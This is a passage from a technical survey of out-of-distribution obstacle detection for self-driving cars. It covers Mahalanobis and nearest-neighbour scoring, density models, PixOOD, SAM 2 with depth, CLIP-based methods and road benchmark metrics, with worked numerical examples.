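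When features do vary together, the same weighting applies along tilted axes. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as

D_c(z) = a_1²/λ_1 + a_2²/λ_2 + … + a_d²/λ_d

where a_i is the offset from the class mean along axis i and λ_i is the variance along it. Axes with very little variance count heavily. In one of the networks that Janiak and colleagues tested, these axes provided most of the useful signal, so a developer who discards them to save memory may discard the detector's ability to find unknown objects.

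### Why the length of a feature vector matters

Müller and Hein investigated why Mahalanobis detectors work well with some networks and badly with others. They used classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and set each threshold so that 95% of known images passed. With SwinV2, 58.2% of the images of unknown objects in the NINCO dataset also passed as known, compared with 31.3% for an older vision transformer, although SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). In this literature, FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass, whereas on road benchmarks it is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged.

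The lengths of the feature vectors explain this. If each class followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), vectors from one class would all have almost the same length, because the squared length is a sum of more than a thousand terms whose random variations largely cancel. In SwinV2, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes. The OOD score also rose with length for known and unknown images alike, so unknown images with short vectors were accepted as known. Mahalanobis detectors sometimes miss black or single-coloured images, which seem easy to detect, because these images often activate a network only weakly and produce short vectors.

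Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its own length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the scores. For SwinV2, this cut the share of NINCO images that passed from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five sets of unknown images, the average share that passed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three networks got worse. Two of these already had vectors of nearly constant length, which supports the explanation. Mahalanobis++ also beat nearest-neighbour scoring on all 44 networks.

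Janiak and colleagues generalise this correction. They divide by a power of the length:

z′ = z / ‖z‖^β

The new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every vector gets length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 100 get lengths 2 and 10, which reduces the difference in length without removing it.

The best β varied from network to network. The detector is meant to work without examples of unknown objects, so instead of tuning β on such images, Janiak and colleagues choose it using two properties of the features of known classes. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which close neighbours differ. The other is how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest to the smallest. Across networks, detection tended to be good when the product of these two properties was low, so they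 calculate the product for a range of β values and use it to choose one. This typically gave better results than fixing β at 0 or 1.

Both papers also test relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance D_0 to the mean of all known data, measured with the covariance of all known data:

relative score = smallest D_c(z) − D_0(z)

The two terms cancel in any direction where a class has the same mean and spread as the full dataset, so variation unrelated to class doesn't affect the score. Janiak and colleagues found the largest gains with networks that had no further training on ImageNet's classes, so the correction may suit frozen models. However, all these tests scored whole photographs, which are a different kind of input from patches of a street scene.

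### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A detector can also keep the known features themselves. It then measures the distance from a new vector z to every stored vector z_i and takes the k-th smallest:

r_k(z) = k-th smallest of ‖z − z_i‖

This method needs no class labels and does not assume that a class is round or forms a single cluster. It uses more memory and time because the vehicle must store all N vectors and, in an exact search, compare each new vector with all of them.

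A larger k makes the score less sensitive to unnoticed objects in the training images, but it also makes rare known objects look unfamiliar. Suppose one training image contains a pallet that nobody noticed. With k = 1, a single stored patch of it is enough to make pallets look familiar, while k = 3 requires three. But if the store holds 20 vectors for wheelbarrows and k is 50, even an exact copy of a stored wheelbarrow vector is scored by its distance to the 50th nearest vector, which belongs to something else.

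*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes industrial inspection detectors that search as PROWL does, but without the averaging. They run a frozen DINOv2 on a few reference images of faultless products, store the vector of every patch, and score each new patch by its distance to the closest stored vector. On road images, a tyre patch could then match another tyre patch, whereas PROWL compares it with the average of a whole car. This requires storing more vectors, since one reference image of 448 by 448 pixels adds 1,024.

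DINOv2 features seem to suit nearest-neighbour scoring. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2 with this method and no further training far outperformed the other foundation models tested. Further training on ImageNet's known classes made detection worse on three of four sets of unknown images.

Nearest-neighbour scoring assumes that the stored examples cover the known data densely. Where they don't, a known object in an unusual view looks like an unknown one. The distance also gives a rough estimate of the probability density around z:

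density ≈ k / (N × volume of a ball with radius r_k)

With d features, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. For d = 384, a 1% larger distance therefore implies a density about 46 times lower. Ranking new vectors by distance may still be useful, but the density estimates are very sensitive to small errors in distance.

### Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows

Some detectors model the density directly and use −log p(z) as the OOD score. A Gaussian mixture adds up several bell-shaped clusters, called components:

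p(z) = π_1 N(z | μ_1, S_1) + … + π_M N(z | μ_M, S_M)

N(z | μ, S) is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, and the weights π add up to 1. For a single Gaussian,

−log N(z | μ, S) = ½ D(z) + ½ log det S + constant

where D is the squared Mahalanobis distance and det S, the determinant of S, grows with the volume that the component covers. The Mahalanobis detector is thus close to a mixture with one component per class, equal weights and a shared covariance. Giving road and vegetation a matrix each repairs the earlier example: the sunlit asphalt scores 4.5 and the pallet 8.1.

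Keser and colleagues fit such a mixture to the features of whole images from a frozen foundation model. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how strongly each image belongs to each component and recomputing the components from the images that belong to them. They choose the number of components using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The components need not correspond to classes, so the method uses no class labels.

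The vehicle stores a mean, a weight and a covariance matrix for every component, but there may be too few images per component to estimate the covariance matrix well. If a developer fits ten components to 3,000 images, each component gets about 300. A covariance matrix estimated from 300 vectors with 1,024 features has zero variance in at least 725 directions and cannot be inverted. The developer can ignore the correlations between features or add a little variance in every direction. But an unknown object may differ from the known data in the directions that had zero variance, and its score then depends on how much variance the developer added. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to use mixtures at the scale of ImageNet without changing the network's training had not succeeded.

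A normalising flow avoids choosing a number of clusters. It learns a function g that turns the known features into one standard Gaussian cloud and that can be run backwards. The density follows from where z lands and from how much g stretches or squeezes the space around it:

log p(z) = log N(g(z) | 0, I) + log |det J(z)|

I is the covariance matrix of the standard Gaussian, with variances of 1 and no correlations. J is the matrix of g's derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g changes volumes near z. Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, so Keser and colleagues use an architecture called RealNVP that makes them easy. Each layer splits the vector into two parts, x_1 and x_2, and changes only one:

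y_1 = x_1

y_2 = x_2 × e^(s(x_1)) + t(x_1)

Here s and t are small neural networks. Subtracting t and dividing by e^s reverses the layer, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. If the input is (1, 3), s returns −0.69 and t returns −1, the layer keeps the 1, halves the 3 and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives (1, 0.5). The standard Gaussian has a log density of −2.46 there, and adding the log determinant of −0.69 gives −3.16, so a flow with this one layer would assign an OOD score of 3.16.

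The vehicle stores only the weights of s and t, and scoring a vector takes one pass through all layers, regardless of the size of the training set. However, training raises the density only at known features. Because the total probability is always 1, the density must fall elsewhere on average, but not necessarily at the features of a pallet. For a pallet, s and t receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, so their outputs may not be sensible.

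### Thousands of patches per image

A detector has to score each part of an image separately to locate an obstacle. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted whole-image scores to pixels and found that the scores that worked best on whole images did not necessarily work best on pixels.

Cost also becomes more important. A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels divides an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels into 3,600 patches. With 768 features per patch, the scores require roughly the following:

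| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one mean | 768 | 2.8 million |
| Prototype bank, 380 vectors | 0.3 million | 1 billion |
| Mahalanobis, 19 classes | 0.6 million | 2.2 billion |
| Gaussian mixture, 10 components | 5.9 million | 21 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 100,000 vectors | 77 million | 276 billion |

Graphics processors can perform trillions of multiplications per second, so even the computation in the last row is feasible, but the detector shares the processor with the rest of the perception system.

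### Nearest neighbours in street scenes

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, applied nearest-neighbour search to street scenes with a method called cDNP, for combined Deep Neighbor Proximity. Its features come from a segmentation network that the researchers trained with labels on the known classes, mostly those of Cityscapes. They keep 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and score each new patch by its mean distance to the three closest:

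s_N = (r_1 + r_2 + r_3) / 3

A selection procedure chooses the 100,000 vectors by repeatedly picking ones that help cover the data well. It runs separately for each class so that road and sky don't crowd out poles. With this many vectors, random selection worked nearly as well.

The "combined" in the name refers to a second score, which uses the segmentation network's class scores s_1 to s_K before softmax:

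s_P = −log(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

In the first section's example, asphalt and pallet had identical softmax shares. This score separates them, with −12.02 for the asphalt and −6.02 for the pallet. cDNP brings s_N and s_P to a common scale and adds them:

s = s_N / max(s_N) + (s_P − min(s_P)) / (max(s_P) − min(s_P))

The minima and maxima come from the training set and stay the same for every new image, unlike PROWL's, which seem to come from each image.

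Galesso and colleagues tested which features to store. For each patch, a transformer computes a vector called a key, which the network uses to decide how relevant the patch is to the others. On RoadAnomaly, a set of web photographs with unusual objects, keys from the last layer gave an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 85%, against 72% for the layer's ordinary output. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, lowered the AUPRC from 86% to 81%. The length of a feature vector carried useful information in this network, so the correction in Mahalanobis++ might not help every detector.

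The method can also use features learned without labels, but with DINO the AUPRC was 68%, compared with 85% for label-trained features. In contrast, further training on known classes harmed DINOv2, though the experiments used different networks and tasks. For patches of street scenes, label training may teach the network distinctions that matter on a road.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, because the nearest and farthest stored vectors tend to become almost equally distant. cDNP works despite this, and Galesso and colleagues attribute part of its success to the way transformers compute features in separate groups, called heads. A transformer with six heads reached an AUPRC of 80%, compared with 45% for one with a single head. The single-head network was also worse at ordinary segmentation, which may explain part of the gap. A test on a convolutional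 network gives clearer evidence, because dividing its features into three groups raised the AUPRC from 31% to 44% while segmentation accuracy hardly changed.

### PixOOD

PixOOD (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) reduces the 1,024 features of an image patch to two numbers and estimates densities only for those. It builds on GROOD, a detector for whole images introduced in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023). The features come from a frozen DINOv2, which was trained without labels, but the rest of the method uses labels for the known classes. One of the two numbers is a class score from a small network trained on these labels. The other is the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 stored vectors per class, called etalons.

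GROOD compares an image with one mean per class, which is too crude for patches. In tests on three road datasets, replacing the etalons with one mean per class lowered the average AUPRC from 95% to 88%.

PixOOD finds its etalons with a variant of k-means clustering. Ordinary k-means minimises squared distances, so a few stray patches can attract many of the cluster centres. PixOOD minimises

loss = average over patches of Σ_k w_k (d_k / β_k + log β_k)

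where d_k is the distance from a patch to etalon k. The weights w_k add up to 1 for each patch and are largest for the closest etalons. At first, each patch influences many etalons, and as training continues the weights concentrate on the nearest. The number β_k adapts to how spread out the patches around an etalon are. For a fixed group of patches, the best β_k equals their average distance to the etalon. Without the term log β_k, training could reduce the loss by making β_k ever larger.

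Etalons that attract too few patches move to a randomly chosen patch and start again. On an artificial dataset with 50 etalons, soft k-means left only 9 useful, while the full procedure left 32. Each etalon should represent a similar number of patches. Etalons therefore lie close together where known data are dense, and a large distance to the nearest one indicates low density.

PixOOD then fits a Gaussian to the two numbers for known patches, p(z | known). For unknown patches it has no data and assumes a very broad Gaussian centred on zero. The ratio of the two densities indicates how strongly a patch resembles the known data:

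r(z) = p(z | known) / p(z | unknown)

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues for likelihood ratios because distinguishing two distributions is less sensitive to errors in high-dimensional spaces than modelling each one accurately.

The final OOD score of a new patch is the fraction of known training patches with a higher ratio. If only 1% have a ratio as low as the new patch's, its score is 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 therefore flags 5% of the known training patches. PixOOD divides a Cityscapes image into 128 by 64 patches, so a 5% rate means about 410 false flags per image. This rate holds only for data like the training patches, and fog could raise it at the same threshold.

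Developers can build one two-dimensional space for all classes or a separate one for each class. With separate spaces, a vehicle can check only whether a patch looks like road or pavement and treat everything else on the carriageway as an obstacle.

The search for etalons took 17 hours on one A100 graphics card, and training the small network took another 18. At run time, processing an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 4.7 seconds in the most accurate setting, which interpolates the features to a finer grid. A car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time. Without the interpolation, processing takes 1.2 seconds, in which the car travels 17 metres, and the average AUPRC falls from 95% to 92%.

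## Detecting obstacles from road confidence, depth and language

PROWL, cDNP and PixOOD compare a new image with stored features of the known classes. Several recent detectors work without these stored features. Some look for gaps in the road surface, some look for regions where a segmentation network gives every class a low score, and others compare parts of the image with written descriptions.

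### Finding the road with SAM 2

In *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026) search for unknown obstacles by first finding the road. They use SAM 2, a foundation model that outlines the object indicated by a user's prompt. The prompt can be points on the object, points outside it or a box around it. Users can't prompt for an unknown obstacle in advance because they don't know what it will look like or where it will be. The road is easier to prompt for because it nearly always fills the lower middle of a forward-facing camera's view.

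SAM 2 receives the same prompt for every image. Three points spread across the lower part of the image indicate "road", two points in the upper part indicate "not road", and a box covers the lower 70%. Without the box, SAM 2 sometimes marked other surfaces with a road-like texture as road with high confidence.

SAM 2 returns several candidate masks, each with an estimate of its own quality and a raw score ℓ for every pixel. The method takes the mask with the highest estimated quality among those that cover more than 10% of the image and touch its bottom edge. It then inverts the road confidence at each pixel i:

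s_i = 1 − σ(ℓ_i)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which Proto-OOD also uses. An asphalt pixel with ℓ = 6 gets an OOD score of 0.002, and a pallet pixel with ℓ = −4 gets 0.98.

The sky and the houses also score close to 1 because they aren't road. The method therefore fills the holes in the road mask, widens the mask by 10 pixels, and searches only inside it. Connected pixels with a score above 0.5 form a candidate. A score above 0.5 means that ℓ is negative, and SAM 2 normally ends its mask where ℓ becomes negative, so a candidate is in effect a hole in the original road mask.

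A known object, such as a car in the lane ahead, can also make such a hole, and the method can't distinguish the car from a pallet because it has no list of classes.

Tall obstacles may cause a different problem. On a flat road, anything taller than the camera's mounting height extends above the horizon in the image, so road pixels can't surround it. Filling the holes would then leave a cow outside the search area, except for a strip about 10 pixels wide where it borders the road. The method could still flag the strip, but it would get the cow's outline wrong.

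### Comparing a candidate's depth with the road around it

Manhole covers, lane markings and shadows can also leave holes in the road mask. To remove these holes, Varghese and colleagues use Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates the depth of every pixel from a single image. They rescale its output to between 0 and 1 in each image, with higher values for closer points. This needs no stereo camera or calibration.

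The road's own depth varies greatly between the bonnet and the horizon, so the method compares each candidate C only with a ring R of road around it:

R = (C widened by r pixels ∩ widened road mask) \ C

Δ = |median depth in C − median depth in R|

The ring is the part of the widened candidate that lies on the road, excluding the original candidate. If Δ is below 0.001, the method discards the candidate as flat.

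Suppose a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels sits 1.5 metres above a flat road, and the horizon is 500 rows above the bottom of the image. A pallet 1.2 metres wide and 14 centimetres high lies 40 metres ahead. Its front face is 2,000 × 1.2 / 40 = 60 pixels wide and 2,000 × 0.14 / 40 = 7 pixels high, so it covers 420 pixels. It meets the road 2,000 × 1.5 / 40 = 75 rows below the horizon.

Models of this kind usually output inverse depth, which on a flat road increases by the same amount with each row down the image. If it runs from 0 at the horizon to 1 at the bottom edge, each row adds 0.002. The pallet's whole front face is as far away as the road at its base, 75 rows below the horizon, so its median inverse depth is 75 × 0.002 = 0.150. The ring's median is the road's value level with the middle of the face, 71.5 rows below the horizon, which is 71.5 × 0.002 = 0.143. The difference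 of 0.007 is seven times the threshold, so the pallet remains a candidate.

A manhole cover at the same distance lies in the plane of the road, so its inverse depth changes from row to row exactly as the ring's does. The two medians are therefore equal, and the method discards the cover.

This works only if the ring is nearly symmetrical, because a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to half a row of pixels. If the edge of the road cuts off part of the ring and shifts its median by one row, the manhole cover gets a difference of 0.002 and remains a candidate. Small errors in the estimated depth could have the same effect. Varghese and colleagues chose a very low threshold so that the check would remove only candidates with almost no measurable difference in depth. The check therefore seldom removes a raised obstacle, but it may leave in many flat false alarms. In their tests, it helped clearly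 on one dataset and barely on another.

The method can also track candidates through a video, matching them between frames by how much their outlines overlap. It confirms a new object only after it has appeared in consecutive frames, which suppresses brief false alarms. However, a ball that rolls further than its own width between frames does not overlap its earlier position, so the method may never confirm it.

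### Obstacles that the SAM 2 method excludes

The method is designed to detect only objects on the road surface, so a deer on the verge is not a candidate until it steps onto the road.

The depth check also discards flat objects. Varghese and colleagues argue that debris or a spill level with the road is usually less dangerous than an object that sticks up, and that the pixel scores partly capture it anyway. But an oil spill can be dangerous without any height, and because the depth check works on candidates, a warning system that uses the final candidates would miss the spill even if all its pixels had scored 0.98. A deep hole in the road could pass the check because Δ is an absolute difference, but only if the depth model registers the hole.

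Candidates of fewer than 200 pixels are dropped as noise. In the example, the pallet's front face covers 672,000 / d² pixels at a distance of d metres, so it falls below 200 pixels beyond about 58 metres. A car at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 55 metres to stop. By the time the pallet is large enough to be kept as a candidate, the car has only about 3 metres left for processing the image and reacting.

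The method can also miss very close obstacles. It ignores any candidate of 500 pixels or more that touches the bottom of the image, because the car's own bonnet produces such a candidate in many recordings. And if an obstacle is so close that it covers one of the three road points, that point prompts SAM 2 to treat the obstacle as road.

The method requires no training on street scenes and no examples of unknown objects, but it does need prompt positions that suit the camera. Varghese and colleagues chose theirs after comparing several prompts on two datasets with annotated obstacles, both of which they also used in their final evaluation. They report that they did not tune the limits of 200 and 500 pixels on the evaluation data.

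### Clusters with low class scores

A vehicle's segmentation network can also help detect unknown obstacles. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, divide an image into clusters and flag those in which the network gives many pixels a low score for every known class.

The features come from InternImage, a large pretrained convolutional network. K-means groups them into five clusters, separately for each image. Nayal and colleagues chose five because most street images contain four or five kinds of thing, which leaves a cluster for something unexpected. A second network, the decoder, computes a raw score z_c for each known class c at every pixel. The method keeps only the highest:

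m = max over c of z_c

In the first section's example, m is 12 for the asphalt and 6 for the pallet. For each cluster k, the method calculates the share of pixels whose highest score is below a threshold τ:

r_k = (pixels in cluster k with m < τ) / (all pixels in cluster k)

For Cityscapes, τ is 1.5, and the method flags a whole cluster if r_k exceeds 30%. Suppose a boulder forms one cluster of 50,000 pixels, and 20,000 of them have a highest score below 1.5. Here r_k is 40%, so the method flags all 50,000 pixels, including those on a shaded side that the network confidently misclassified as road. PROWL's vote inside a mask works similarly, but it requires a majority and a separate network to draw the masks.

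With only five clusters per image, a small obstacle is unlikely to get its own cluster. One feature vector from this part of the network typically covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a pallet of 420 pixels corresponds to fewer than two of the 8,192 vectors in a Cityscapes-sized image. Those vectors would probably join the road's cluster and make up far less than 30% of it. When Nayal and colleagues varied the number of clusters, the objects the method kept detecting were the larger ones.

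The threshold τ is the same for every image, so an empty road need not produce any flags, but fog could lower the scores across a whole scene below τ and cause all of it to be flagged.

"Training-free" here means that nothing needs training once the segmentation network exists. The decoder was trained on labelled Cityscapes images. Nayal and colleagues estimated τ from the network's scores on the training images, which requires no unknown objects. They chose a share of 30% because it best balanced finding unknown objects against raising false alarms, and measuring that balance requires images with marked unknown objects. For a second benchmark, with more varied scenes, they changed the settings to six clusters, a τ of 1.1 and a share of 40%.

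### Comparing gaps in the road with class names

Several detectors use CLIP to bring in language. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raised the cosine similarity between the vectors of matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched pairs. The vector for a photograph of a car is therefore close to the vector for the sentence "a photo of a car". The sentence's vector can serve as a prototype, so 19 sentences could replace the 380 outlined objects in PROWL's road bank.

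Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use CLIP to check gaps in the road. They find the gaps with Mask2Former, a segmentation network that outputs around 100 masks per image, each with a set of class probabilities. In their copy of the network, the 20th mask consistently covers the road. They trace the outline of this mask and fill it in to get a polygon, P_road. The candidates are the parts of the polygon that the road mask M_road leaves out:

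R = P_road and not M_road

As with SAM 2, a candidate is a gap in the area detected as road, and it may be a known object such as a car or a pedestrian. Yan and Elger therefore crop each candidate and compare it with 19 sentences, one per Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". Softmax turns the similarities into shares. If one class has a share above 80%, the candidate counts as known. Otherwise its pixels receive an OOD score of 0.99.

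As in the first section, the shares add up to 100% even if nothing matches well. CLIP commonly multiplies similarities by 100 before applying softmax, which makes small gaps decisive. Suppose a cut-out pallet has a similarity of 0.22 to the car sentence and 0.17 to each of the other 18. The share for "car" is then

1 / (1 + 18 × e^(−5)) = 89%

and the pallet passes as a car, although 0.22 may be a poor match in absolute terms.

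Yan and Elger address this with optional extra prompts, which are broad descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". If the pallet has a similarity of 0.24 to that prompt, the share for "car" falls to 12% and the method flags the pallet. In their tests, the extra prompts helped substantially on one of five datasets and made little or no difference on the other four.

One reason may be that "unexpected" describes an object's relation to its surroundings, and cutting the object out removes most of those surroundings. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025) warn that applying CLIP directly to single objects loses this context. Resolution is also a problem, because CLIP's image network usually takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels. A pallet of 60 by 7 pixels would have to be enlarged several times, which adds no detail.

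The final score map also includes areas away from the road. For these, Yan and Elger rely on Maskomaly, an earlier method that combines two maps:

S = 0.6 × S_r + 0.4 × S_a

S_r starts at 1 everywhere and falls wherever Mask2Former confidently recognises a known class. If a pixel belongs to a mask with probability 0.95 and the mask is a car with probability 0.9, S_r falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. S_a rises wherever one of four particular masks is active. Pixels in candidates that CLIP has confirmed as unknown then get a score of 0.99, whatever their earlier score. Yan and Elger write that candidates CLIP recognises as known get 0.05, but their final formula leaves the earlier score in place. Under that formula, CLIP can't cancel an alarm that Maskomaly has already raised.

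The method adds no training, but it uses Mask2Former, which was trained on labelled Cityscapes images. It also depends on hand-picked masks. The four in S_a were picked because they had responded to anomalies, which someone could only have noticed by looking at images that contained anomalies. The mask numbers are specific to one trained copy of the network, so a developer who retrains it would probably have to pick new ones.

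### Training image features to match text

He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use text earlier, while training the detector. Their method, VL-Anomaly, is mainly meant to reduce false alarms on background such as clouds or trees of an unusual colour, which belong to known classes but can look different from the training examples.

VL-Anomaly doesn't use handwritten sentences. Each class gets a prompt that consists of 16 vectors, which training adjusts, followed by the class name. CLIP's text network turns the prompt into a vector t. A small added network then learns to move each pixel's feature vector v towards the text vector of its correct class y:

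loss = −log( e^(cos(v, t_y)/τ) / Σ_k e^(cos(v, t_k)/τ) )

The sum runs over all known classes, and τ is now a learned scaling factor that starts at 0.07. The loss has the same form as Proto-OOD's contrastive loss, except that it pulls a pixel towards a class name instead of towards other objects. Clear and cloudy patches of sky both move towards "sky", which should make the clouds look less unusual. A similar loss applies to whole masks.

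For a new image, VL-Anomaly combines three numbers for each class k:

S = 1 − max over k of (0.7 × conf_k + 0.2 × text_k + 0.1 × image_k)

Here conf_k is the segmentation network's confidence, text_k is the similarity between the aligned features and the class prompt, and image_k is the similarity between the whole image and that prompt. Since image_k is the same at every pixel, it can favour classes that occur in the scene but can't locate anything.

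Suppose, using invented values, that the network is 50% confident that a reddish tree is vegetation, with a text similarity of 0.9 and an image similarity of 0.3. The tree's score is 1 − (0.35 + 0.18 + 0.03) = 0.44. A pallet that the network labels "road" with the same confidence and image similarity, but a text similarity of only 0.2, scores 0.58. The lower text similarity accounts for the whole difference. But if the network were 95% confident that the pallet was road, the pallet would score 0.27, well below the harmless tree. With a weight of 0.2, text similarity can help when the network is unsure, but it has too little influence to correct a confident mistake.

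VL-Anomaly also needs more supervision than the other methods in this section. He and colleagues first train on labelled Cityscapes images and then on auxiliary outliers made from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so the method is not zero-shot. They chose the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 by hand, using several datasets, and call this a limitation.

### Prompting a model to point out what is unusual

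Large vision-language models take an image and a written request as input, and some can also ground their answers by linking a phrase to a region of the image. *Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary OOD Object Detection and Grounding using Vision Language Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Bose and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model in a framework called zPROD, built by a team that includes several of PROWL's developers. zPROD prompts the model to find OOD objects in the scene or on the vehicle's own track, and grounding gives their locations without a lengthy exchange of text.

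zPROD involves no training on the target domain. What counts as unknown probably depends less on a written class list, as in PROWL, than on what the model learned about traffic scenes before anyone prompted it. That knowledge may be very useful, because the model can have learned that pallets exist and that they don't belong on a motorway. It is also much harder to inspect than a list of 19 classes.

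In *CoT-Segmenter* (2025), GPT-4 examines the scene and writes text prompts, and GroundedSAM outlines the regions that match them. GroundedSAM is unlikely to outline an object that GPT-4 leaves out of the prompts. Because the prompts are readable, a developer can check whether the system missed a pallet because GPT-4 left it out or because GroundedSAM failed to find it.

### What each method takes an obstacle to be

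PROWL, by Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, treats an object as an obstacle if it is unlike the listed classes. The clustering method and VL-Anomaly share this assumption but measure unlikeness differently. The SAM 2 method assumes that an obstacle is not road and that it rises above or sinks below the road. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the road that match no class name, and add Maskomaly's scores for the rest of the scene. zPROD and *CoT-Segmenter* require an obstacle to be something a model can pick out from a description.

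Even with networks that made no mistakes, these assumptions would lead to different warnings:

| Object | Unlike the listed classes | Not road, within the road area | Raised above the road | Fits "an unexpected object on the road" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet in the lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped car in the lane | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Oil spill in the lane | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
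| Deer on the verge | Yes | No | No | No |

The stopped car is a hazard, but a system that looks only for unknown objects leaves it to the ordinary object detector. The deer is a hazard only if it moves onto the road. A system that flags anything outside its class list would detect the deer while it is still on the verge, but it would also flag a park bench beside it, since neither is among the 19 Cityscapes classes.

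## What the road benchmarks show

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test images with scoring rules, so researchers can compare detectors on the same task. The road benchmarks differ in what their annotators count as an unknown obstacle, such as a deer on the verge. They also differ in the size of their obstacles, which part of the image is scored and who can see the labels. As a result, the SAM 2 method with depth has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 15% on one benchmark and 51% on another.

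### The test sets

| Test set | Images | Unknown objects | Area that counts | Unknown share of that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | Real objects on German roads | Road only | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static, public part | 30 | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images | Whole scene | Not given |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, public part | 100 | Real objects from LostAndFound, relabelled | Whole scene | 0.3% |
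| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Photographs from the web | Whole scene | Not given |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Photographs from the web | Whole scene | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Real objects on Swiss and German roads | Road only | 0.3% |

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are the anomaly and obstacle tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. The percentages are calculated from pixel counts that Chan and colleagues published for that benchmark and its predecessors. They also made "NoKnown", a version of LostAndFound without the images in which children and bicycles were labelled as anomalies, because both occur in the Cityscapes training images.

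The number of images in a test set is a poor guide to the range of obstacles and conditions it covers. LostAndFound-NoKnown has three times as many images as RoadObstacle21, but they are video frames from 12 scenes and show only seven kinds of object. RoadObstacle21 has 31 kinds, and it includes night, snow and dirty roads, while LostAndFound has only clear weather. In RoadAnomaly21, every image shows a different scene. Chan and colleagues collected another 85 images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the training data.

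The LostAndFound labels are public, so developers can tune a method on them, even unintentionally. For the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, Chan and colleagues keep the test labels private and score submissions on their own server. They released only 10 labelled images for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, so that developers could check their software.

Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one unknown object, and the obstacle track consists of roads with obstacles ahead. Neither track measures how often a detector raises a false alarm on an empty road, so the results wouldn't show any that PROWL's rescaling may cause there.

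The objects in Fishyscapes Static are pasted into the images. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) left this set out of their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, because many detectors train on images with pasted objects and may learn to recognise the pasting. They also left out RoadAnomaly because its photographs often show the road from a height and angle that no car camera would have.

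### Precision, recall and false positives

At a given threshold, every pixel falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are unknown pixels that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are unknown pixels that it misses. False positives (FP) are known pixels that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are known pixels that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

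recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are really unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the flagged region and the obstacle, divided by the total area the two cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

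All of these depend on the threshold. AUPRC removes this dependence by lowering the threshold step by step, plotting precision against recall and taking the area under the curve. Suppose an image has only two unknown pixels, with the highest and fourth-highest scores. When the threshold reaches the first, precision is 100%. When it reaches the second, the detector has flagged four pixels, two of them unknown, so precision is 50%. The average of these two precisions, 75%, is the usual estimate of the area, which is why some papers call AUPRC average precision.

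FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%, so lower is better. Benchmarks normally compute both AUPRC and FPR95 over the pixels of all test images together, so a detector's scores need to be comparable across images.

### A thousand pixels among two million

Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a 2,048 by 1,024 image belong to an obstacle, and a detector reaches 95% recall with a false-positive rate of 5.58%, the rate Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report for PROWL with CutLER on RoadObstacle. The detector correctly flags 950 obstacle pixels, but it also flags 5.58% of the other 2,096,152 pixels, or about 117,000. Its precision is therefore 950 / 117,915, or 0.8%.

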